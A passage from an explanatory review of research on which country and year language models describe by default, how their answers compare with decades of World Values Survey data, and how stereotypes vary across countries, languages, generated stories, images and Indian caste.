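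Recent text also contains stereotypes, so these results don't show that old text is the source of the stereotypes in today's commercial models. The copies trained on novels from the 2010s still made the nurse a woman in about three quarters of their answers. If a current model writes "she" for a nurse, it may have learned that from text written last year, and deleting everything from before 2000 might make no difference.

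Single-period models also can't be used to measure how much old text influences a model trained on a mixture of periods. The 1950s novels were the last text the 1950s copies were trained on, which gives the novels far more influence than they would have among billions of web pages. A model trained on all periods at once can also adapt to the period a prompt suggests, whereas Talkie-1930 was trained only on old text.

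In a direct experiment, researchers would train one model on all of a mixed snapshot and another on the same snapshot without the older text, then compare their answers to prompts that mention no date. This would be very expensive for a large commercial model, but it need not be for a small one. Kocur trained all three Polish models on a single rented graphics card for about $104.

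## Which year and which country today's models describe by default

Researchers can find out which period and country a model's answers resemble by comparing them with opinion surveys that have repeated the same questions for decades. The largest is the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and interviews a representative sample in each participating country about every five years. The seventh and latest round of interviews, or wave, began in 2017.

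Three research groups have compared models' answers with surveys from different years. One found that the answers agree best with the newest survey, and the other two found that they often resemble an older one. Random error would produce most of this apparent lag. There is stronger evidence that models give much the same answer whichever year the prompt names.

### Predicting how a population would answer

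In all three studies, the model estimates how a group of people would answer a survey question. A typical prompt begins with "Consider adults living in Argentina in 2017", followed by a question, such as how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10, and an instruction to give a probability for each point on the scale. The researchers then compare these probabilities with the percentage of survey respondents who chose each point.

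This differs from asking a model for its own opinion. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked four models World Values Survey questions, and their answers about abortion were more progressive than the world average. A model could give such an answer and still correctly predict that most people in a particular country would disagree with it.

Comparing only the most common answers would miss a lot of change. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018, but it was still the most common answer. Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, therefore measure the distance between two full sets of answers. For a question with K evenly spaced answers in a fixed order, the distance is

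W = (sum of |F₁(j) − F₂(j)| for j = 1 to K − 1) / (K − 1)

F₁(j) is the share of people in the first survey who chose answer j or an earlier one, and F₂(j) is the same share in the second survey. W is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if everybody has moved from one end of the scale to the other.

Suppose a survey question has four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the percentages of people choosing each shift from 40/30/20/10 to 10/20/30/40 between two surveys. A model predicts 30/30/25/15 for the older year and 25/30/25/20 for the newer one.

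| Cumulative share | Survey, older | Survey, newer | Gap | Model, older | Model, newer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 40% | 10% | 30 | 30% | 25% | 5 |
| Up to "agree" | 70% | 30% | 40 | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| Up to "disagree" | 90% | 60% | 30 | 85% | 80% | 5 |
| Sum of gaps | | | 100 | | | 15 |

The largest possible sum is 300 points, so the population moved by 100/300 = 0.33 and the model by 15/300 = 0.05. The model moved in the right direction, but only 15% as far as the population.

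### The default country

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compares eight models' answers to 144 questions with those of people in 66 countries and regions. Each score is 1 minus the distance between the two sets of answers, so a perfect match scores 1. When the prompt named no country, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but only 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. The other models matched similar countries best. DeepSeek-R1 did not match China especially well, although it handles Chinese text well.

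These scores need a baseline because some countries are easier to match than others. Liu and colleagues also calculated how well the average of all countries' answers fits each country. This average fit Chile better than DeepSeek-R1 did. Chile's high score therefore partly reflects how close Chileans' answers are to the survey average, and it isn't evidence that the model leans toward Chile. The model and the average fit the United States about equally well. The model fit some rich countries better than the average did, but it fit most other countries worse.

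Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, provide another way to look for a default country. They asked four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) ten World Values Survey questions on topics such as religion, abortion, trust and what children should learn at home. The answers place each country on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to "self-expression", which covers tolerance and political participation. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

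When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' real positions. A guess at the exact centre would have been closer, so the models' default population is not a world average. Gemini's default was most like its own descriptions of Uruguay and the United States. The defaults of GPT-5.5 and Claude were most like their descriptions of Argentina and Uruguay, and Qwen's was most like its descriptions of Taiwan and Singapore. The default isn't simply American, although the United States was among the five closest countries for every model except Claude.

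Naming the country removed most of the error, leaving an average of 0.15 to 0.24 units. The remaining error does not simply depend on how much text the web has in a country's language. Common Crawl has about eight times as many pages in Japanese as in Persian, but the models placed Iran more accurately than any other country, and Japan was among the three they placed least accurately. Four of the five largest errors were for Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan.

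The 2021 version of GPT-3, an early model without much post-training, shows what the skew could look like. More than 93% of its training data was in English. For *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) had it summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. GPT-3 turned Australia's gun policy into a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel into a call for immigration control. It turned a passage of feminist criticism by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice based on supposedly natural differences between men and women. The researchers chose texts whose values differ from those common in the United States, so these examples do not show how often the model made such changes. It made fewer changes to United Nations documents, which many countries had negotiated.

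### Asking in the local language

The language of a prompt can also suggest a country. Liu and colleagues translated their prompts into eight languages and tested ten countries. In some versions, they also told the model to answer as someone from the country. The table shows the average score of the eight models.

| Prompt | China | Germany | Uruguay |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 0.812 | 0.841 | 0.863 |
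| Local language, no country | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.864 |
| English, country named | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.868 |
| Local language, country named | 0.859 | 0.877 | 0.873 |

For China and Germany, asking in the local language helped about as much as naming the country, and doing both helped more. For Uruguay, asking in Spanish without naming the country made almost no difference, probably because Spanish is spoken in so many countries. Across all models, countries and versions of the prompt, asking in the local language improved the match in more than 82% of 240 comparisons.

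An earlier study by Esin Durmus and co-authors found no such benefit when they translated questions for a Claude model into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. They used the probabilities the model gave each answer option, whereas Liu and colleagues had models write out percentages, which usually match survey results better. Either the method or the choice of model may explain the disagreement. In any case, the improvement is modest. A user in Beijing who writes in Chinese gets a somewhat more Chinese default, but writing in Spanish barely changes the default for a user in Montevideo.

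### The default year in forty countries

It is harder to tell whether the default is also out of date. Liu and colleagues found 75 questions that appeared in each of the last three waves, which began in 2005, 2010 and 2017. The models' answers agreed most closely with the newest wave.

The close fit with the newest survey wave is limited evidence that the models track changes in opinion over time. The test covered only the five to eight countries that each model matched adequately, most of them rich, such as Australia, Germany and Japan. The researchers chose these countries using data from the newest wave, which may have biased the result towards it. The prompts also named no year. If a model's answers are fairly liberal and opinion in rich countries has become more liberal, the newest survey will fit best even if the model has not learned when opinion changed.

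Daryani and colleagues included many more countries, 40 in all. Each had taken part in at least three survey waves between about 1999 and 2023, and 14 had taken part in four. They asked the models every question ten times and averaged the answers. To find a model's default year for a country, they named the country but no year, then looked for the survey closest to the model's answer on the map. They left out four countries that had hardly moved on the map. Across the other 36, the default year was on average 7.0 years before the latest survey for Claude, 6.0 for GPT-5.5, 4.7 for Qwen and 4.5 for Gemini.

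They then named the year of each survey in turn, to see whether the models would move a country as its people had moved. In ten countries, including Germany, Brazil and Thailand, opinion had shifted in a clear direction. The median share of the real movement that each model captured was:

- Claude Opus 4.8: 45%
- Gemini 3.6 Flash: 56%
- GPT-5.5: 58%
- Qwen3.6-Plus: 68%

The models therefore represent some change, and the direction was roughly right for most countries. But nearly every country in the sample moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could get the direction right by moving all of them the same way. To test for this, Daryani and colleagues shuffled each model's predicted changes between periods. For example, they might compare the change a model predicted for 2005 to 2012 with the actual change from 2012 to 2017. If a model's predictions reflect when each country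 changed, shuffling should make them less accurate. It did for Gemini in every version of the analysis and for Claude and GPT-5.5 in some, but never clearly for Qwen. Qwen had captured the most movement, but apparently not its timing.

The models did even worse on countries where opinion moved one way and then sharply back. There were six of these (Indonesia, India, Jordan, Japan, South Korea and Zimbabwe), and the four models reproduced only four of the 24 possible reversals: GPT-5.5 for Japan and Indonesia, Claude for Japan, and Gemini for Jordan. To count, a model's answers had to change direction by at least 120 degrees at the right survey wave and move at least half as far as real opinion did. Claude's answers for Zimbabwe changed direction at the right wave but covered only 19% of the distance. The latest American wave is from 2017, so the study couldn't test whether the models reproduce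 the fall in acceptance of same-sex relations that Gallup recorded after 2022.

Naming the year of the latest survey made almost no difference compared with naming no year, even though the models' answers still had substantial error. The average effect ranged from 0.005 units worse to 0.009 units better, while the remaining error was 0.15 to 0.24. A model that already described the present correctly would also change little when given the year, but it would have little error left.

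### Ten thousand pairs of surveys

Saha and colleagues looked at individual questions instead of a country's overall position. They combined the World Values Survey with the International Social Survey Programme, which returns to topics such as family, work and religion about once a decade. This gave them 10,360 pairs, each matching an older and a newer year for the same question in the same country. The pairs cover 408 questions and 72 countries from 1985 to 2022.

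The researchers tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen. A model can fail to track change in a country because it has little information about that country. To reduce this problem, they dropped the quarter of each model's cases in which its answer to the question without a year was furthest from every survey.

When the prompt named no year, the newest survey was the closest match in 46% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. The oldest was closest in 37% to 38%, and a survey in between was closest in the rest.

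When the prompt did name a year, it barely affected most models' predictions. Where opinion had shifted between the two surveys in a pair, both of a model's predictions were closer to the same survey in 80% to 87% of cases. Each prediction was closer to the survey from its own year in only 9% to 15%. For moderate shifts, DeepSeek-V3 gave identical percentages for both years in 56% of pairs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 16%.

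The models' predictions differed between years more often when the real change was large, but they underestimated its size. In pairs with a distance of at least 0.20, the median predicted change was between 26% and 40% of the real change, even excluding identical predictions. GPT-5.4's predictions changed with the year most often, but its median was the lowest. For these pairs, naming the older year slightly improved the prediction for that year, by 0.03 to 0.05.

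For smaller changes in opinion, naming a year made predictions slightly worse on average. Using the model's undated answer for both years would have been right about both more often than using its dated answers. The models also predicted a noticeable change in about a third of the pairs where opinion had hardly changed.

### How much of the lag is chance

The survey nearest to a model's answer can't be later than the latest one available. An error that puts a country ahead of the latest survey therefore counts as zero lag, while a similar error in the other direction may count as several years. Because these errors don't cancel out, any inaccurate model will seem to lag, even if it is no more likely to be behind than ahead.

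Daryani and colleagues used World Values Survey data for the United States from 1999, 2006, 2011 and 2017. Someone who picked one of these years at random would be 18, 11, 6 or 0 years behind the latest, or 8.75 years on average. All the models they tested had a shorter average lag than that.

The same calculation works for all 36 countries. A random pick is on average 1 wave behind in the 22 countries with three surveys and 1.5 waves behind in the 14 with four:

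- average lag: (22 × 1 + 14 × 1.5) / 36 = 1.19 waves;
- newest survey chosen: (22 × 1/3 + 14 × 1/4) / 36 = 30%.

| | Average lag (waves) | 95% interval | Newest survey closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 1.19 | – | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.97 | 0.69–1.25 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.89 | 0.61–1.19 | 42% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.69 | 0.39–1.03 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.67 | 0.39–0.94 | 56% |

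By this measure, Claude's default years can't be told apart from random picks, and GPT-5.5's are borderline. Gemini and Qwen do better than chance, but random error could produce much of their measured lag of two thirds of a wave. Suppose a country moves the same distance between each of three waves. A model's estimates are centred on the newest position, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is twice that distance. The newest survey will be closest to the model's estimate 60% of the time, the middle one 17% and the oldest 23%. The average lag is then 0.17 + 2 × 0.23 = 0.63 waves, almost the same as Gemini's, although this imaginary model has no bias towards the past.

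Errors of that size are plausible for some countries. At least eight of the 36 moved less than 0.15 units in a decade, which is no more than the models' typical error in placing a country.

ChronoCulture's results look similar. Llama 3.3's default was slightly more recent than a random pick, according to Saha and colleagues' comparison with an equal chance for every survey. With exactly two surveys, the newest was closest in 54.6% of cases, against 50% by chance. With three or more, it was closest in 36.3%, against 30.9%. The newest survey matched in fewer than half of cases overall, but this doesn't indicate a lag, because many questions had three or more surveys to choose from.

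The direction of the errors is better evidence, because it can show whether a model is ahead of the surveys or behind them. Most countries moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model that describes the past should place them too close to the traditional and survival ends of the map. However, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Qwen placed countries too close to the self-expression end on average, and Gemini showed no bias on that axis. On the traditional-secular axis, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini leaned slightly towards the traditional end, while Qwen leaned towards the secular end. Qwen was therefore ahead of the surveys on both axes, even though its default year was 4.7 years behind.

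A small real lag is still possible, especially for Claude and GPT-5.5. If a country moves in a straight line and a model's errors are unbiased, the model should place the country closest to its newest survey at least half the time. These two models fell short of that, but only ten of the countries clearly moved in a straight line. Claude also placed countries too close together on the traditional–secular axis, at 65% of their real spread, which could make its placement of a country that has moved away from the others look out of date.

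The measure can also miss a lag. A model that described the United States exactly as it was in 2017 would get a perfect score of zero, although its description would now be nine years old.

### Stuck in the past, or insensitive to time?

A model stuck in the past would give the older answer for both years. A model insensitive to the year would also give one answer for both, but that answer could be close to either survey. In ChronoCulture's shifted pairs, both predictions were closer to the older survey in 38% to 42% of cases and to the newer one in 41% to 45%. This nearly even split fits insensitivity to the year much better than it fits a model stuck in the past.

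This distinction matters for value-lock because a model that always described 1999 would understate acceptance wherever it had grown, while a model that ignores dates will be too accepting on some questions and not accepting enough on others. Retraining a model that ignores dates on newer text may not teach it to distinguish between years. These results are therefore weak evidence that models default to older norms when a prompt gives no date, but good evidence that models understate how much norms change over time.

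Old pages in a web crawl could help explain this. If a model blends what people wrote over 20 years, its answer will tend to fall somewhere between the older and newer surveys. This is a guess, since none of the three groups examined training data. Infrequent retraining is a poor explanation because the data for Claude Opus 4.8 ran to January 2026, several years after the surveys.

A model may also have learned more about the past than these prompts bring out. Both studies that named a year did so in a few words, whereas Zhao and colleagues shifted Llama 2's factual answers by giving it a year and several examples from that year. Daryani and colleagues point out that a model that fails to respond to a date may still have the information in its weights.

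### Differences between topics and regions

Saha and colleagues also counted how often a model was right about both years, meaning that each prediction fell within 0.10 of the survey result. For pairs with a distance of at least 0.10 between the two surveys, the average across models depended heavily on the topic:

| Topic | Both years right |
|---|---|
| Family (Social Survey Programme) | 40% |
| Gender roles and family (World Values Survey) | 30% |
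| Role of government (Social Survey Programme) | 22% |
| Social inequality (Social Survey Programme) | 20% |
| Democracy and political engagement (World Values Survey) | 17% |

Lack of knowledge about democracy does not explain the models' low figure for it. When opinion on the topic was stable, they were right about both years in 71% of pairs, one of the best results for any World Values Survey topic. When opinion shifted a lot, their answers moved in the right direction for 94% of the shifts about family but only about half of those about democracy or social inequality, which is no better than chance.

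Accuracy also differed by region after large shifts in opinion. In the World Values Survey, the models were about equally accurate for Western countries (71%), the Middle East and North Africa (72%) and sub-Saharan Africa (73%) when opinion had barely changed. After large shifts, accuracy fell to 35% for Western countries, 19% for sub-Saharan Africa and 16% for both the Middle East and North Africa and South and Southeast Asia. The gap remained when every country was weighted equally. It was much smaller in the Social Survey Programme, where accuracy was 30% for Western countries and 23% to 29% for the other regions with enough data.

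A test that uses only one year would therefore miss some of the national skew. The models can describe Egyptians and Canadians about equally well when neither group is changing, but still be worse at reflecting changes among Egyptians.

### From survey answers to stereotypes

Most of these survey questions are about values, such as the importance of God or trust in other people. None of the ten questions that Daryani and colleagues used is about the roles of men and women. The question closest to measuring an attitude towards a social group is about homosexuality. The models' predictions averaged 4.3 on its ten-point scale, compared with 3.6 in the surveys. The comparison is rough because the two averages weight countries differently, but it does not suggest that the models make populations look less accepting than they are.

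Some World Values Survey questions measure stereotypes more directly. *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps* (2026), a study of film characters, lists three that the survey repeated in the United States between 1990 and 2019. They ask whether men make better political leaders than women, whether men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, and whether university matters more for a boy than for a girl. A model that predicts how many people in a country agree that men make better political leaders is predicting how common that stereotype is there.

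Liu and colleagues singled out these three questions and a fourth, about business executives, but only to check that each model's answers were consistent with one another, which they were. ChronoCulture's results for gender roles and family suggest that models follow large changes in these views better than changes in political opinion, though the models are still wrong about at least one of the two years in most pairs. Neither Daryani's nor Saha's group reports a default year for gender questions alone.

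The studies have other limits. Their surveys end in 2022 or 2023. A national average can also hide groups that moved in opposite directions, as Republicans and Democrats have in the United States. None of the three studies included the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

The largest limit is that a model can correctly predict how common a stereotype is in a country and still use it far more often in its own stories. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) surveyed people in India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually does each of 12 jobs and 10 household tasks, because there was little such data from outside the West. The models reproduced a country's pattern when asked about it, but they put men in the roles too often when they generated media in local languages.

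## Stereotypes that differ between countries and pass between languages

A model can predict a country's survey answers fairly well and still misjudge its stereotypes, because people in different countries stereotype different groups, or the same group in different ways. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *KoBBQ*, give the example of drug use, which Americans associate with poor people and South Koreans with rich ones. A model that learned mostly from English text could go wrong abroad in several ways:

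- Its developer may miss a stereotype that matters locally. Some South Koreans regard people from the Chungcheong region as slow, and a test written in the United States has no question about them.
- The model may import a foreign stereotype. In a Korean story about a rich man and a poor man, it might make the poor one the drug user.
- The model may describe a people as outsiders see them. Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023), in *SeeGULL*, asked raters about the idea that Indians smell bad. All three raters in North America recognised it as a stereotype, and none of the three in South Asia did.

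More Korean text might correct the mistake about drugs, but it would also teach the model that people from Chungcheong are slow.

### Collecting stereotypes region by region

Jha and colleagues wanted to collect more stereotypes about nationalities around the world than a research team could write by hand. They showed three older language models two known examples at a time, each pairing a nationality with a trait, and had the models continue the list. This produced 80,977 candidates, many of them noise. For each of eight world regions, the researchers picked the 1,000 candidates whose traits were most specific to one country and showed each to three people who lived in the region. The raters said whether the belief was common, not whether they shared it.

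At least one rater recognised 7,750 of the pairs, but all three recognised only 1,171, so people in the same region often disagreed. To compare regions, the researchers also asked people who identified with a region but lived in North America.

| Pair | Raters in the region who recognised it | Raters in North America who recognised it |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, gangsters | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Nigerian, scammers | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
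| Japanese, greedy | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Colombian, poor | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Indian, smell bad | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Nepalese, mountaineers | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

At least 10% of the stereotypes were familiar only to the raters in North America. With three raters in each group, a difference of one vote means little, but a stereotype that all three raters in one group recognise and none in the other do is harder to dismiss. The North American raters had probably heard what their neighbours say about people like them, so they are well placed to report how outsiders see them.

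The first SeeGULL dataset was in English. For *SeeGULL Multilingual*, Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure in 20 languages and 23 countries, using Google's PaLM 2 to generate candidates, and collected 25,861 stereotypes. Of the 9,251 about nationalities, only 949 also appear in the English dataset. The true overlap is somewhat larger, because near-synonyms count as new stereotypes, but a translated English list would clearly have missed many.

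Raters who shared a language but lived in different countries often disagreed about which stereotypes they recognised. Bhutani and colleagues had people in Portugal and Brazil rate the same 1,138 Portuguese pairs. At least two of the three raters recognised 45.4% of the pairs in Portugal and 74.6% in Brazil, so the majority judgement must have differed on at least 29% of them. For instance, all three raters in Portugal knew the stereotype that Crimeans are thieves, but none in Brazil did. Some of the gap could be because Brazilian raters were readier to say yes. There were similar gaps between Spanish-speaking raters in Spain and Mexico, and between Bengali-speaking raters in India and Bangladesh.

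Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) collected the stereotypes in *SHADES* from people instead of models. They recruited 43 native and fluent speakers of 16 languages, who wrote down every stereotype they could think of from places where they had lived. The group translated the statements into English and from there into the other languages, and each contributor marked the ones that people would recognise in the places they knew. The final set had 304 stereotypes from 37 regions, covering age, weight, occupation and many other topics as well as nationality. Gender stereotypes were by far the most widely shared, but some others were also widely recognised. One contributed by a Hindi speaker, that children are pure at heart, was familiar in more than 30 regions.

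Each method misses some stereotypes. Contributors write only what occurs to them, and a few people cannot represent every minority in their country. A language model can generate many more candidates, but only ones that resemble what it has learned. A stereotype that people mostly repeat in conversation and seldom write down may never reach the raters.

### Rewriting an American test for Korea

Researchers can also adapt an existing test. In BBQ, a widely used American test, the model reads about two people from different groups and answers a question such as which of them is bad with technology. In half of the cases, the text does not give the answer, and the model should reply that it is unknown.

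For KoBBQ, four Korean researchers sorted the American templates by whether they suited South Korea. They dropped 48, including one about neighbours who hear gunshots and wonder which family owns guns. In another 42, the stereotype existed in Korea but applied to other people. For example, the American version of a question about an undocumented worker targets Hispanic employees, whom the researchers replaced with groups that Koreans had chosen in a survey. In the other 107, just over half of the total, they kept the stereotype and changed only the details, so that a grandfather struggles to order a taxi outside an E-Mart instead of a Walmart.

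The final test also contains 119 templates that the researchers wrote themselves, most of them about region of origin, education, family structure and politics. For each stereotype, they asked 100 South Koreans which group it applied to. They discarded it if more than half said it did not exist, or if the rest did not agree clearly enough on the group. They discarded over half of the templates about sexual orientation and politics this way. Jin and colleagues conclude that Koreans hold fewer distinct stereotypes on those subjects, though respondents may also have been reluctant to admit that they knew them.

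They then tested six models from 2023. When the text does not give the answer, the bias score is:

bias = share of stereotypical answers − share of answers that go against the stereotype

GPT-3.5 correctly replied "unknown" in 62% of these cases and had a bias score of 0.165, so about 27% of its answers must have followed the stereotype and 11% must have gone against it. GPT-4 was right in 96.5% of cases, but its mistakes followed the stereotype about six times as often as they went against it. Across the models, the new Korean templates produced the lowest accuracy and the highest bias in these cases.

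Machine translation would have understated the bias. On the templates that kept the American stereotype, GPT-3.5 had a bias score of 0.183 with the careful Korean version and 0.120 with a machine translation. Jin and colleagues suggest that the models did not fully understand the machine-translated text, and a model that misunderstands a question has less opportunity to apply a stereotype.

Researchers have also made similar tests for China, Pakistan and India. A test in a country's language can still cover another country's stereotypes. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) was necessary because an earlier Bengali test covered stereotypes in India, while most Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh.

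### Gender associations in 25 languages

Some differences in stereotypes between languages come from the text people write in them. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) used word embeddings to measure how closely text in 25 languages links women with family and men with careers. They compared the results with those of 656,636 people worldwide who had taken an implicit test of the same association. Speakers tended to show a stronger association when the text in their language did. The strength of the association in the text was also related to how often a language has separate words for men and women in the same job, like "waiter" and "waitress".

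The number of participants makes the average for each language precise, but the comparison covers only 25 languages. The relationship might exist because text shapes what people think, or because people write what they already think. In an announcement from Carnegie Mellon University, Lupyan said the relationship persisted under various controls, suggesting that language has a causal influence. Lewis noted that critics consider the implicit test unreliable and called for experiments.

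The direction of cause hardly matters for a language model, because in either case text in one language contains a stronger gender association than text in another, and a model trained on that text can learn the difference. English need not be involved unless the training text includes translations from English.

### Stereotypes that leak between languages

Most commercial models learn many languages with a single set of weights, so a model can answer a question in Hindi with a fact it learned from an English page. Stereotypes could transfer in the same way. Cao and co-authors tested for this in *Multilingual large language models leak human stereotypes across language boundaries* (2023). They asked speakers of English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi which traits people associate with various social groups, and measured the same associations in three older models (mBERT, mT5 and GPT-3.5). They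 then estimated how much a model's associations in one language reflected the views of people who speak the others.

If a model's Hindi associations with a group resemble American or Russian views in ways that Hindi speakers' own views don't explain, some of those associations have probably leaked from other languages. Cao and co-authors found leakage in all four languages, including both flattering and insulting associations. Hindi was the most affected and Chinese the least. One possible reason is that the web has little Hindi text for such a widely spoken language, so models have less local material to learn from. But the evidence is correlational, because nobody removed the English text from a model's training data to see whether its Hindi associations changed.

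*Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) compares six models trained from scratch on text in one or several of five European languages. With the same total amount of text, multilingual training led to less bias than training on one language, in all five languages and on both bias tests. Stereotypes could still have passed between languages, because mixing languages could weaken each one's stereotypes while also spreading them to the others.

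The experiment provides little evidence about local stereotypes, however, because both tests were machine translations of American ones. The models were also weak. Four of the models trained on a single language scored between 32% and 35% on a multiple-choice reading test where guessing would give 25%.

Stereotypes can also be similar across languages because people in different countries share them. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 16 gender stereotypes in English and 29 other European languages. The strongest stereotypes were the same in every model and language: that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. The models may have carried these ideas from English text into the other languages, but Europeans may also share them, as SHADES would suggest. Because *EuroGEST* used the same 16 stereotypes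 in every language, it could not have detected a uniquely Finnish stereotype about women.

Bhutani and colleagues tested local stereotypes more directly. They asked models questions such as which of four people is "orderly" (a Bahraini, a Japanese, a Mozambican or a Somali) and included an unsure option. The table shows how often four older models chose the stereotypical answer when asked in the local language and in English translation.

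| Model | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 61.3% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 43.0% | 33.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 39.7% | 41.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21.0% | 15.3% |

Testing GPT-4 Turbo only in English would have missed more than a fifth of its stereotypical answers. The difference was smaller for the other models, and reversed for Gemini Pro. PaLM 2's high score calls for some caution because the same model had suggested the stereotypes. Even so, the models often reproduced local stereotypes, including Thai ones, when asked in English.

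Older models performed too poorly in some languages to be tested properly. When Mitchell and colleagues asked five small chat models whether they agreed with stereotypes, none gave meaningful answers in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi or Marathi. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews tests like these and finds that results vary between languages, with no single pattern.

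### Stories in ten languages

More recent evidence comes from *StereoTales*, by Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026). Most of them work for Giskard, which sells testing for AI systems and therefore has an interest in finding problems that other tests miss. They have published their code and data, so other researchers can check the results.

Twenty-three models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote short stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave a situation, such as a job interview, and one fact about the main character, such as religion or income. The model had to make up everything else. With 79 facts and 36 situations, each model wrote 2,844 stories per language, for a total of about 650,000 across all models and languages. Three other models then recorded each character's age, job, origin and other attributes.

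To find associations, the researchers compared how common attribute b is among characters with attribute a and among all characters:

lift = P(b given a) / P(b)

If 15% of Jewish characters worked in finance but only 5% of all characters did, the lift would be 3. In the main analysis, an association counted if it was statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. For comparisons between languages, the researchers dropped the lift requirement, because a Hindi prompt produces so many South Asian characters that it distorts the ratio. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom judged which associations reinforce a harmful stereotype.

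Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. Twelve linked Jewish characters with finance, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote stories containing stereotypes even though it scores 99.7% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of bias.

About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, for example, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. A smaller set, including the link between women and administrative jobs, appeared in all ten. The prompt's language therefore brings out local stereotypes as well as some that the model uses in every language. The researchers did not trace the shared stereotypes to English text, and speakers of different languages may simply have many of them in common.

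The language also affects where characters come from.

| Prompt language | Most common origin | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| English | Latin America, 37% | North America, 33% |
| French | Europe, 31% | North Africa, 24% |
| Spanish | Latin America, 67% | Europe, 9% |
| Portuguese | Latin America, 80% | South Asia, 3% |
| Chinese | East Asia, 47% | North America, 17% |
| Arabic | Middle East, 48% | North Africa, 25% |
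| Hindi | South Asia, 84% | North America, 3% |

Only 2.7% of the characters in the Portuguese stories were European. Someone in Lisbon who asks for a story in Portuguese will usually get a Latin American character, probably with Brazilian stereotypes. Bhutani and colleagues found that people in Portugal recognise far fewer of the same stereotypes than Brazilians do.

Le Jeune and colleagues also argue that models working in a given language become more biased against groups that are minorities among its speakers, but their results only partly support this. They listed such groups for each language in advance and predicted more harmful associations about them in that language than in others. Of the 26 comparisons with enough data, seven showed a clear increase, four a clear decrease and fifteen no clear difference. French stories contained more harmful associations about Jews and sub-Saharan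 Africans, and Dutch stories contained more about people from the Middle East. But none of the eight comparisons for Muslims showed an increase.

Three of the four decreases were for Christians, in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. The researchers suggest that in the other languages, "Christian" often evokes a particular group that the model already stereotypes, such as working-class Latin American immigrants in English. If so, the measured religious stereotype is partly a stereotype about class and origin.

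The British panel is a larger problem for comparisons between languages. About 90% of its members were white, and they may have missed insults that readers in Delhi would notice. The count of harmful associations in Hindi and Arabic is therefore probably too low, and the missing ones are likely to be the most local.

### Nationalities in generated images

Image generators fill in details of a person's appearance that the prompt leaves out. In *ViSAGe* (2024), several of the researchers behind SeeGULL used its list of stereotypes to test Stable Diffusion, an older image generator, on 135 nationalities. They kept only stereotypes that a picture can show, such as a sombrero, and left out vaguer ones such as "attractive". Stereotypical features were three times as likely as other features to appear in images of the corresponding nationality. Even when the prompt named only a nationality, the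 images tended towards the stereotype, especially for countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Captions may be part of the reason image models reproduce outsiders' stereotypes of a country. People have little reason to mention nationality when they caption a photograph of a Mexican accountant at a desk, but they are quite likely to write "Mexican" under a picture of a man in a sombrero. A model trained on such captions will connect the nationality with the costume, even though hardly any Mexicans dress that way at work. Because this association comes from how people label pictures, it could persist in a new collection of images.

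### Caste in India

Caste is a system that has long assigned social status by birth in India. Brahmins traditionally rank highest, and Dalits, whom members of higher castes once called untouchable, rank lowest. A Brahmin and a Dalit may have the same nationality, religion and language, and an American form would put them in the same racial category. StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ have no category for caste, so a model can do very well on all three without answering any questions about it. Even the Hindi comparisons in StereoTales covered minorities defined by religion or world region, such as Muslims and East Asians, rather than by caste.

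In India, surnames often indicate caste. A 2025 *MIT Technology Review* investigation, excerpted by The Living Library, describes how the Indian sociologist Dhiraj Singha asked ChatGPT to improve the English in a job application. ChatGPT also replaced his surname with Sharma, a name associated with privileged castes. Singha attributed this to the model choosing what was "most likely or most probable" for the writer of an academic letter. An American test for racial or gender bias would not have caught the change, because it involved neither race nor gender.

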